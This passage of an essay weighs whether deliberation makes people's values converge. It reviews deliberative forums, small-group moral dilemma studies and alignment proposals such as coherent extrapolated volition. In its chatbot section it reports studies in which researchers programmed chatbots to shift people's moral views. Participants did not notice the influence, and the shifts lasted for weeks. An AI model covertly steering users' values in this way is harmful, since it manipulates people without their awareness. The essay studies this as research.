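In the second row, participants notice that the concerns they share favour the same options. In the third, they discover that they had agreed only on slogans and care about different things. Their policy rankings are as far apart as before and they now agree less about the considerations, but the index rises by the same amount. A rising index can therefore accompany convergence, no convergence or divergence. Niemeyer and colleagues want to know whether people's disagreements about policy reflect their disagreements about what matters, and they state that they are not measuring consensus.

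This makes the index a better test of something like meta-agreement than single-peakedness is, because copying an orderly ranking from a party is easier than copying a ranking together with dozens of reasons that fit it.

However, the index does not isolate values, because the considerations mix values with facts. In a dispute about a road through an Australian rainforest, one statement was that no development should be permitted in World Heritage areas, and another was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs. Two people could come to sort the statements more similarly because both had learned something about erosion.

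### Nineteen forums and two control groups

The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied. Eleven of those rises were significant at the 5 percent level in a one-sided test for improvement. On average, taking part raised a participant's score by 0.113. Only 387 of the 722 participants completed the surveys needed for the analysis, so the average may not describe the whole group.

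Two of the studies had control groups, whose members answered both surveys without deliberating. These are the scores in *How Deliberation Happens*.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uppsala, briefed on how to deliberate | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Uppsala, wrote its own rules and had mindfulness training | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala, control | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian jury on genome editing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
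| Australian jury on genome editing, control | 0.43 | 0.45 |

All three deliberating groups improved and neither control group improved much, which suggests that deliberation had an effect. But the Uppsala control group had twenty members, and its score fell by 0.12 without any deliberation. That is as large as the average gain from deliberating, so a change of this size in any one small forum is weak evidence that deliberation caused it.

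Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity should usually lower the index rather than raise it, because people who go along with the majority on policy would not change their reasons. Conforming on both would raise the index, but the researchers also found better consistency among pairs of participants who still disagreed about both. Participants might also have absorbed a framework from the experts, though the researchers think this is unlikely when advocates from opposing sides address the group.

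Preparation helped most. The researchers graded forums on a five-step scale, from groups with almost no introductions to groups that worked out their own rules of discussion and trained in mindfulness. Each step up was associated with a 0.076-point increase on the index. Longer forums did no better, although none lasted more than four days. On complex issues, forums with more direct influence on policy tended to do worse, which the researchers attribute to participants acting strategically.

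In a forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics left once they realised their views would not prevail, and the group's reasoning then improved. A group can therefore become more coherent when the people who fit it least leave, which makes the index weaker evidence of what a whole population would think.

### Twelve jurors and a rainforest road

Twelve jurors in Far North Queensland spent four days considering whether to upgrade, maintain or close the Bloomfield Track, which runs through the Daintree rainforest. Their score rose from −0.07 to 0.49, the largest rise of any group.

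This case gives some support to the idea that apparent conflicts can hide agreement. At the start, the jurors agreed much more about the considerations than about what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to misleading claims by both environmentalists and developers, which kept people from applying concerns they already shared. By the end, the jurors agreed about the policies too. Because that agreement grew from concerns they already shared, the case provides little evidence about people whose concerns differ.

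In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while the jurors were taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. They call the private thinking in that first phase "deliberation within" and suggest that it matters more than theorists of deliberation tend to assume.

The sample was only twelve people, and the order of events may have exaggerated the contrast. Participants received the information first, so it could have settled the easy questions and left only the rest for discussion. Still, the finding fits the results from Europolis and from the chatbot that questioned people before they talked, where some of the change also came before any discussion. If people do much of their reconsidering alone, a study that looks only at the group discussion will miss that part.

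### Two minutes to agree about abortion

Moral dilemmas let researchers measure values more directly because the scenario fixes most of the facts. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) gave four dilemmas to the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. People privately rated how acceptable each act was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they felt. They then formed groups of three and had up to two minutes per dilemma to agree on a rating. The speakers told them there was no advantage in agreeing. Afterward, everyone rated the acts privately again. The study collected complete data from 3,288 people, and the researchers ran a shorter version with 582 people at a TED conference in Vancouver.

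Depending on the dilemma, between 34 and 56 percent of people gave an extreme rating of 0 or 10. Even so, almost three-quarters of the later private ratings in Buenos Aires came from people whose group had agreed on a number.

Navajas and colleagues compared two ways a group of three might reach agreement. Under majority rule, two people with similar views win over the third, so a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10 should agree more easily than one that starts at 0, 5 and 10. If the person in the middle mediates, the second group should agree more easily. The evidence favoured mediation, since evenly spaced groups agreed more often and the middle member had the most influence on the group's number.

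Groups were also more likely to agree when the middle member was confident, or when the member who found the act least acceptable was unsure. The researchers call confident people with moderate views "confident grays". Such people are less rare than one might expect, since 29 percent of those who rated abortion at 20 weeks a 5 put their confidence at 8 or more.

Part of the advantage of evenly spaced groups may be a statistical artefact. When 98 students rated the dilemmas twice without talking, and the researchers sorted them into imaginary groups afterwards, ratings in the evenly spaced groups also moved slightly closer together. But only 13 percent of the students with extreme ratings changed them, compared with 46 percent of people who had talked, so discussion clearly had an effect.

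Its effect on the crowd as a whole gives less support for convergence. The table shows the standard deviation of the ratings in Buenos Aires.

| Act | Private, before | Agreed by groups | Private, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two siblings have sex once, using contraception | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Parents smother a crying baby to hide their family from soldiers | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| A couple chooses abortion at 20 weeks | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
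| Researchers delete a seemingly self-aware program that asks them not to | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The ratings that groups agreed on were closer together than people's private ratings, which could be mistaken for convergence across the whole crowd. They were closer partly because each one blends three views and the groups that failed to agree are missing. But when people rated the acts alone again, their ratings were more spread out than at the start on three of the four dilemmas.

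Members of the same group may still have moved closer to each other, as Boulder's residents did while the two Colorado cities moved apart. In groups that reached agreement, the starting opinion of the person at one extreme influenced the later private rating of the person at the other, but it had no detectable influence in groups that didn't agree. Navajas and colleagues found that 42.5 percent of debates moved the group's average towards the middle of the scale and 41.1 percent moved it away, although the moves towards the middle were larger.

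### Groups that judge by outcomes

Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami tested whether groups also make different kinds of moral judgments than individuals do. They used dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number of people. Approving of such an act is the "utilitarian" answer, because utilitarians judge acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare. Participants judged the dilemmas alone, then together in small groups, then alone again.

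In one study, groups gave more utilitarian answers than individuals did. According to the study's highlights, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), discussion did not change individual judgments, and people consented to verdicts that they "did not necessarily buy into personally". The researchers take this as a sign of conformity. People also felt less stress after judging as a group, so sharing the decision may make it easier to approve of something distressing. In the introduction to her doctoral thesis, Keshmirian discusses a related proposal, that people use groups to protect themselves from the negative consequences of their own decisions.

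A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, used a statistical model to identify how group judgments differ from individual ones. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but no less sensitive to moral norms and no more willing to act in general. In the weighted-sum model, a group behaves as if it put more weight on outcomes than individuals do and the same weight on rules. If Keshmirian's result holds here too, members do not keep the group's weights when they later judge alone.

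A procedure that collects only joint verdicts could therefore record priorities that hardly anyone in the group holds. The Buenos Aires result is a little more hopeful because some of the agreement persisted in people's private ratings, but they gave those ratings within minutes of talking.

People's moral judgments can also shift when nobody offers an argument. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, showed 2,159 people everyday disputes from Reddit, such as whether someone was wrong to hide being a millionaire from a partner. After giving a verdict, some participants learned what share of Reddit users had agreed with them. In this group, people changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9 percent of judgments, compared with 5.3 percent in a control group. Among people who weren't already at the top of the confidence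 scale, 25.9 percent grew more confident, compared with 8.6 percent in the control group.

Some of any change in moral judgment after a discussion may therefore come from social comparison alone.

### Chatbots with a moral programme

In two studies from 2026, researchers set chatbots to push people's moral views in a chosen direction and checked whether the change lasted.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave one chatbot deontological principles, according to which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and gave another utilitarian ones. The researchers measured participants' leanings with a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013. It uses two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, a harmful act prevents something much worse, so rules and outcomes point in opposite directions. In the other, the harm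 achieves too little to be worthwhile, so both count against it. Write H for the share of acts that a person rejects when the benefit is high, and L for the share she rejects when it is low. Her two scores are then:

U = L − H

D = H / (1 − U)

U, the utilitarian score, measures how much the size of the benefit changes a participant's answer. D, the deontological score, estimates how often the participant rejects harm when not deciding by outcomes. If a participant rejects 9 of 10 harmful acts when the benefit is low and 4 of 10 when it is high, U is 0.5 and D is 0.8. Because the scores are separate, one can rise without the other falling. These scores are about as close as any of these studies comes to measuring the weight people give to different values, but they cover only the conflict between rules and outcomes.

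In the first experiment, 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Their average scores, which the researchers appear to have standardised, were as follows.

| Chatbot | Score | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
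| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principles by a little over 0.8 and hardly changed the other score. After two weeks, participants had kept about 72 percent of the deontological gain and 81 percent of the utilitarian one.

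Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants internalised the arguments. That may be right, but the final test used the same dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered the answers they reached. A test with new dilemmas would have been more convincing.

Their second experiment asked 274 Americans about policies that the chatbots never mentioned. Participants who had talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on the deontological measure than a control group. The researchers estimate that this difference made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 proposed policies, which ranged from abortion rights and gun restrictions to the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. The effect was largest for abortion rights, where it lowered agreement by an estimated 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. Because the policies have little in common politically, Lyu and colleagues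 suggest that these participants had become wary of approving anything new that might violate a moral rule. These estimates assume that the higher deontological scores caused the lower support, which the experiment could not check.

The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores but had no detectable effect of this kind on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because people who care more about outcomes can still disagree about what the outcomes will be. This is the reverse of Ann and Ben's case, since people's priorities have moved closer but their different beliefs still lead them to disagree about policy.

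The other study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), was smaller. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with one that made neutral conversation. The first chatbot argued for leniency on acts the participant had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5.

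Among the 26 people with data in both directions, ratings of the acts they had judged mildly rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7 after two weeks. Ratings of the acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over time, but the changes between the second and third ratings were not significant. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one was trying to influence them.

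The title's phrase "moral values" overstates what changed. Participants changed their ratings of particular acts, and a chatbot can change a rating without changing anyone's values by suggesting that the manager's relative had been ill. Participants' views on how severely to punish the offenders changed much less consistently, which also suggests that something narrower than their values had changed.

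Regression to the mean could also explain the results. The acts discussed with the neutral chatbot averaged 5.4 both before and after, but they included harshly and mildly judged acts, whose drifts towards the middle would cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

### Malleability and convergence

In the Hong Kong ratings, people who had condemned an act became more lenient about it, and people who had excused it became stricter. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to move people in these directions, so the ratings alone don't show that moral opinions converge on their own. If the chatbot had been told to push each person further from the middle, the same skill might have produced polarization.

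In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the two groups started out almost identical. Two weeks after talking to different chatbots, they were 0.52 apart on the deontological score and 0.77 apart on the utilitarian one. Each group had moved towards its chatbot's principles, so the conversations created a moral disagreement between the groups.

People who move toward whichever side argues with them are malleable, but this doesn't show that their values converge. Neither study tested for convergence, because no participant heard advocates of both sides argue about the same case, which was also true of the canvassing experiments. The results don't rule out convergence either, since someone who has heard only one side's arguments is far from fully informed. But the results are evidence against the assumption that moral values are too stable for a conversation to change, and therefore against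 treating any lasting change as a sign of what a person really cared about all along.

### What moved, how far and for how long

The table sorts the main results by what most plausibly changed: factual beliefs, framing, policy attitudes or values.

| Study | What moved | How far | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 forums (Niemeyer and colleagues) | Mostly framing: policy rankings came to fit considerations better | 0.113 on the index, on average | Measured only at the end |
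| Queensland jury | Policy attitudes, probably through facts and framing | −0.07 to 0.49 on the index | Measured only at the end |
| Groups of three (Navajas and colleagues) | Judgments of particular acts | Towards the middle about as often as away from it | Measured minutes later |
| Group dilemmas (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami) | The group's verdict | More utilitarian together, no change in private | Gone when people judged alone |
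| Rules or outcomes (Lyu and colleagues) | Something close to values: the pull of rules or of outcomes | A little over 0.8, in the chatbot's direction | About three-quarters left after two weeks |
| Strict or lenient (Teng and colleagues) | Judgments of particular acts | Up 1.3 or down 0.4 on a nine-point scale | Still there after two weeks |

Some of these placements are uncertain. Someone who changes her judgment about abortion at 20 weeks could be giving the foetus a different weight, or she could have thought for the first time about why a couple might wait so long. Even a stylised dilemma doesn't hold every belief constant. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject a harmful act because they doubt it would save anyone, even when they are told that it would.

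The forums gave people balanced information and several days to deliberate, and the fit between their reasons and their preferences improved. The clearest shift in something like the weight people give a value came from one-sided conversations with a machine, which left two groups of similar people further apart.

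## From a weekend of discussion to idealized reflection

Nobody has ever had unlimited information and as much time as they needed to think it over, so anyone who expects values to converge under those conditions has to extrapolate from much shorter periods of reflection. A well-run weekend of discussion is about the best starting point available. Whether it can support the extrapolation depends partly on what idealized reflection is supposed to be.

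### Four versions of the endpoint

Jürgen Habermas called his version the "ideal speech situation", in which people make and answer every argument and everyone weighs all of them free of coercion. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin and his co-authors put this at the unattainable top of a scale that runs down to conversations in which nobody says anything of substance, and they place most everyday political talk far nearer the bottom. Habermas linked ideal discussion chiefly to agreement on norms, the rules that everyone affected could accept. He thought that questions about how to live well could have different answers for different people and communities, so two people could take part in an ideal discussion and still care about different things.

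Luskin and his co-authors use a more individual idea, the full-consideration attitude, which is the attitude a person would hold on an issue with unlimited information and reflection. They take it "axiomatically" to be the one that best fits her values and interests. The definition doesn't require two people to have the same full-consideration attitude. The theory is that good discussion moves a group's actual spread of attitudes towards the spread of its members' full-consideration attitudes, which may be narrower or wider.

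*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should extend this idea to humanity and work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

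It is easy to read this as a prediction that humanity's wishes will converge, but convergence works more like a filter in the proposal. The AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and holds back where they don't. Three things weaken the case for acting on a wish:

- Spread: the extrapolation could come out several ways.
- Muddle: the wish contradicts itself.
- Distance: the wish would be hard to explain to the person as she is today.

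Agreement also depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, so a strong, clear preference among 10 percent of people might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60 percent. Blocking an outcome takes less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular one. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building these rules in from the start, because they might make it too hard to improve the process later. But he kept the principle that if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". He also thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover. So the proposal needs some convergence to be useful, but it can work despite a good deal of disagreement.

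Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to specify a goal of this kind precisely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined "indirect normativity" for giving an AI a procedure for finding out what to value, instead of a list of values. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) presents one such procedure, though Christiano said it was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In it, a hypothetical person with vast computing power and as much time as she likes eventually states a goal. The procedure works only if her views eventually settle, but it doesn't require that other people would reach the same conclusions.

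Christiano has since described a slower version, in which AI systems handle the competition for money and power while real people go on talking, refining their norms and raising new generations. He worries that people who separate to deliberate in peace may find it hard to come back together.

### From short discussions to long ones

The argument from deliberation experiments to shared values has three premises:

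1. Discussion moves people towards the views they would hold with full information and reflection.
2. As people move, their views come closer together.
3. More discussion of the same kind would keep moving them that way until little disagreement remained.

If all three are true, fully informed and reflective people would largely agree. Hardly anyone states this argument so explicitly, and the organisers of Deliberative Polls don't make it. But anyone who cites a poll as a reason to expect values to converge needs a similar argument.

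### Measuring progress towards an unknown point

Luskin and his co-authors define how "appropriate" an attitude is by its closeness to the full-consideration attitude. With A for the attitude a person holds and A* for the one she would hold after full consideration, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

appropriateness = 1 − |A − A*|

Suppose Ann's support for a wind farm rises from 0.4 to 0.6 over a weekend. If her full-consideration attitude (A*) is 0.9, her appropriateness has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, but if A* is 0.1, it has fallen from 0.7 to 0.5. Her survey answers are the same in both cases. *Deliberative Distortions* acknowledges that nobody knows A*, and its argument only requires that A* exists.

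Political scientists have tried to estimate something close to what people would think after idealized reflection. They usually use survey data to find how opinion varies with political knowledge among people of similar backgrounds, then predict what everyone would think if they all knew as much as the best-informed respondents. This gives a useful estimate of the effect of ignorance. But the method treats a high score on a quiz as full information, and it assumes that well-informed people don't differ in any other relevant way from less-informed people of similar backgrounds.

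Participants also learn facts, and their policy attitudes come to fit their values and considerations better, which is indirect evidence that discussion helps. It is reasonable to conclude that most of them move in the right direction on most policies.

However, that conclusion is about policies. A person's full-consideration attitude best fits the values they already have, so it can't show that reflection would improve or change those values. Ann and Ben could both reach their full-consideration attitudes to a wind farm and still disagree, because they weigh cost and the environment differently.

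To get from there to shared values, one has to assume that reflection would also change what people care about and bring their values closer together. Yudkowsky does let values change, because his extrapolation includes people's wishes to be better people. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and wants to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. This goes well beyond correcting a mistake about a box, and a weekend spent learning about energy prices is poor evidence of how such extrapolation would change people's values.

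### Three curves through the same two points

There is only weak evidence that discussion makes people's views converge, even on policy. In the 21 polls covered by *Deliberative Distortions*, the spread of opinion within groups hardly shrank. Opposing camps did move closer in some cases, however, which raises the question of what would follow if they usually did.

Take two parties that begin 4 points apart on a scale from 0 to 10 and end a weekend 3 points apart, roughly as in Dallas. Let t be the number of weekends they have spent deliberating. All of these formulas fit both measurements exactly:

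- Convergence: gap = 4 × 0.75^t
- Plateau: gap = 2 + 2 × 0.5^t
- Approach, then divergence: gap = 4 × 0.7^t + 0.2t

| Weekends | Convergence | Plateau | Approach, then divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.36 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 2.06 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

One would expect the plateau if half of the original gap came from mistakes and half from different values. In the last curve, people still clear up their mistakes, but they also work out, more slowly, what their own principles imply. This gives them new things to disagree about, and after twenty weekends they are as far apart as when they started.

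A second weekend would hardly help tell the curves apart. If each party has 200 participants and the standard deviation within each is 3 points, the standard error of the gap is 0.3 points, which is more than the largest difference between the curves at that stage. By the fifth weekend, the convergence and plateau curves are more than a point apart, and a study of that size could distinguish them.

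A follow-up survey some months later is no substitute, because the participants have spent those months in ordinary life.

### Averaging and stubbornness

Two standard models of social influence also agree at first and then part ways. The statistician Morris DeGroot published a model in 1974 in which everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published one in which people also keep some attachment to the opinion they started with. For two people, the rules are:

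- DeGroot: new view = w × own current view + (1 − w) × the other's current view
- Friedkin–Johnsen: new view = s × own original view + (1 − s) × (the average from DeGroot's rule)

Suppose Ann and Ben are updating the weight they put on cost, which starts at 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Ben. In the DeGroot case, each person's new view is three-quarters their own current view and one-quarter the other's (w = 0.75). In the Friedkin–Johnsen case, each person's new view is halfway between their own original view and the simple average of both current views (s = 0.5, w = 0.5).

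| Round | DeGroot: Ann, Ben | Friedkin–Johnsen: Ann, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.700, 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.600, 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.550, 0.450 | 0.600, 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.525, 0.475 | 0.600, 0.400 |
| In the end | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.600, 0.400 |

The two models give the same result after one round. In DeGroot's model, the gap between Ann and Ben then keeps halving until it vanishes. In the other, they have already moved as far as they ever will, and they take opposite sides whenever the environmental benefit is between 0.67 and 1.5 times the cost. That range is narrower than the original 0.43 to 2.33, but they could still disagree about many wind farms.

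DeGroot's model guarantees consensus in groups of any size, provided that everyone gives some weight to their own view and can influence everyone else, directly or through intermediaries. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, two stubborn people with different starting views are enough to prevent consensus. If only Ann is stubborn, everyone ends up at 0.7, her starting view. They settle on her view because she was less willing to move, regardless of whether she was right.

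Opinions drifted back after Dallas, which looks more like stubbornness than pure averaging, although forgetting would look much the same. Both models also leave out arguments. Four neighbours who all start at 0.33 will stay there under either rule, whereas people who pool their arguments for a wind farm can all become keener on it. The models show that early convergence can come from processes with very different endpoints, but they don't help us decide which process occurs when people reason.

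### The order in which people learn things

"More of the same" also assumes that the route people take doesn't affect where they end up. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares describes colleagues who hold a strong form of this assumption. They think it shouldn't matter who builds a well-designed AI, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well", an endpoint that people would reach from many different starting points.

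Yudkowsky was less sure. He expected that the same Fred would probably design a different AI if his life went differently. He also allowed that different reasonable ways of defining the extrapolation might lead to different stable results, or might all lead to much the same one.

The experiments give some reason to worry that the conclusions people reach may depend on which arguments they hear first. Simulated groups gave too much influence to whoever spoke first, and people who talked to chatbots with opposing moral principles came away disagreeing. Nobody in either case heard every argument, so someone who believes in an attractor can reply that the effects of order would eventually disappear. But that reply is another claim about what would happen after more deliberation than anyone has observed.

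### Ten hours against a lifetime

The first Deliberative Poll gave participants about ten and a half hours of organised discussion. Fifty years of adult life contain 292,000 waking hours, at 16 a day, so the discussion took up about one hour in 28,000. Luskin and his co-authors accept that a few days can hardly cancel the effects of a lifetime, and they expect discussion only to reduce those effects.

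Idealized reflection would have to last longer than the life before it, perhaps vastly longer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, compares people today to walkers who set off from one spot and have gone only 10 metres. They are bound to be close together, which is little evidence of where they will be after 100 miles. Two people walking in straight lines 5 degrees apart would be separated by 87 centimetres after 10 metres and by 8.7 miles after 100 miles.

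The image assumes the walkers are on open ground. If the land slopes down to one valley, they will meet there whichever direction they start in. People can therefore agree about everything observed so far and still disagree about whether Soares's attractor exists.

People would also change during such a long period of reflection. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game turns out. The scientist's education gave him a desire that the hunter-gatherer could not have described. Forethought expects advanced technology to change people much more, since they could enhance their minds, copy them into computers, or rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities.

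The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with something like full information, which might need a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world could be a pattern of light and mirrors that Carlsmith can't see the point of. If galaxy-sized versions of Ann and Ben agreed about the mirrors, it would be odd to say that Ann and Ben share values. Yudkowsky's "distance" is meant to handle such cases by having the AI give little weight to a positive wish that today's person finds incomprehensible. But the more the AI discounts distant wishes, the more it has to rely on wishes close to people's current ones, which conflict.

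People might also decline to follow their better-informed selves. MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought suspect that most people today would find their idealized selves alien, or would not want to act on their advice even after hearing the arguments. They compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

### The best case for convergence

Much disagreement rests on mistakes. Forethought grants that two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Others have adopted their party's position without examining it. Optimists argue that little disagreement may remain once the errors and partisanship are removed. In the Queensland jury on the rainforest road, for instance, people who had seemed to be in conflict turned out to share most of their concerns.

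The strongest evidence on this side comes from the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly and Meta's 2023 forum, where groups that never met sometimes moved in the same direction. Politeness can't explain this. The arguments probably do, though the groups in each project also shared briefing papers or an AI mediator, which may also have influenced them. But groups can move in the same direction and still be as far apart as when they began.

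Historical evidence covers a longer period than any experiment. Over two centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women. MacAskill and Moorhouse count this as progress, but they doubt that it shows the effects of reflection, because there are other plausible explanations. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win the major wars. These values may suit industrial economies, in which case they could fade when economies change. Or countries that trade with each other may have reasons to conform. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the federal government, the president of the Mormon church announced a revelation against polygamy, and the church gave it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice, so a change that began under pressure became a sincere belief.

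People with opposing values can all expect convergence, because each expects the others to adopt their values. Yudkowsky imagines a group of unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers to illustrate this. He suggests they would be willing to have an AI extrapolate everyone's wishes a fair distance because they would expect everyone to accept Islam. Confidence that people will eventually agree is therefore weak evidence that they will.

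### Why careful people might go on disagreeing

The political philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that reasonable people will disagree about deep questions even when nobody is ignorant, selfish or illogical. He called the sources of this disagreement the "burdens of judgment". Evidence can be complex and conflicting. People can agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Concepts are vague in hard cases, and people interpret them in light of their whole life experience, which differs from person to person. Often there are serious moral considerations on both sides of a question.

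Unlimited information would lighten some of these burdens. It could settle what the evidence shows and, if people could share each other's experiences, perhaps narrow the differences that come from leading different lives. It is less clear how it would settle how much weight Ann and Ben should give to cost. Rawls was describing free societies, not minds with unlimited time, so he doesn't prove that ideal reasoners would disagree. But he does give a reason not to assume that all remaining disagreement comes from somebody's mistake.

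Carlsmith questions whether "what she would value on reflection" has a single answer even for one person. A novel might reliably turn altruists into egoists without any falsehoods or bad logic. An altruist who reads it will think it improved her understanding, but if she avoids it, she will be glad she did. It is unclear whether her idealized self would read it. She could go by her present opinion of how she ought to reflect, but that opinion may be confused, and she may want to revise it. She could instead go by what her idealized self would choose, but that is circular, because a procedure, even brainwashing, can turn her into someone who approves of it.

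Carlsmith allows that many reasonable procedures might give roughly the same result. If they don't, there is no single fact about whether Ann and Ben would converge, because they might agree under one pair of procedures and disagree under another.

MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They ask whether most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. If there are objective moral truths, people may come to agree on them, but the truths could be so strange that few would want to act on them. If there are no such truths, there is little to make different people's views converge. Even two utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has yet had. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such open choices "free parameters".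 They add that people agree on health and wealth today partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that this agreement may break down once everyone has plenty of both.

MacAskill and Moorhouse report that a surprising number of people who commented on drafts disagreed, thinking that even a global dictator, in the right conditions, would work out what makes the future valuable and pursue it. The argument is also limited by its very high standard. They believe that a small moral disagreement could eliminate most of the future's value, so they count even nearly complete agreement as failure. Partial convergence might be enough for a more modest purpose, such as ruling out outcomes that almost everyone would hate.

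They put more hope in trade between people who still disagree. Suppose most people wanted a fairly familiar utopia and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Because of arguments like this, MacAskill raised his estimate of the future's expected value, given that humanity survives, from under 1 percent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 percent.

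### An experiment that would tell more

A better test would run for longer. Members of the French convention on assisted dying met over nine weekends, so researchers can keep a group going well past the point where the three curves separate. They would survey participants after every weekend, including those who had dropped out, because the people who leave are likely to be the ones the others failed to persuade.

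A test of whether values converge would also need many groups that never mix. Suppose 400 people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 3, and researchers divide them at random into 40 groups of ten. If the members of each group simply average their opinions until they agree, the standard deviation across all 400 people falls to 3/√10, or about 0.95, because the groups started with slightly different averages. It falls less if some members have more influence than others. So only a drop well below 0.95 would be evidence that something pulls everyone towards the same view, and only if the groups hadn't all read the same slanted briefing. To guard against this, different teams could write the briefings, and the researchers could vary the order in which groups hear the arguments. If the groups still reached similar ratings, that would be real evidence for an attractor.

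Researchers need to measure values separately from factual beliefs. They could present people with a series of hypothetical wind farms, each with stated effects on cost and the environment, and find the point at which each person switches from no to yes. Ann's weights of 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on the environment imply that she switches when the benefit is 2.33 times the cost. If she later switches at 1.5, her weight on cost has fallen to 0.6, regardless of what she has learned about real wind farms in the meantime. Researchers should use new choices each time, including some on subjects the group never discussed.

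The study would need one control group that only answers the surveys and another that meets just as often to discuss an unrelated topic. The second group would show which effects come from spending nine weekends with friendly strangers.

If the gap in values stopped shrinking while participants were still hearing new arguments, that would count against convergence. If it kept shrinking across separate groups, that would be the first direct support for the extrapolation. Even nine weekends, though, would make up only about one in 3,000 of an adult's waking hours. Forethought expects that advanced AI will let people simulate themselves reflecting for millions of years, from different starting points and by different methods. People could then compare where the simulations ended up, but someone would first have to decide which of them counted as reflection.
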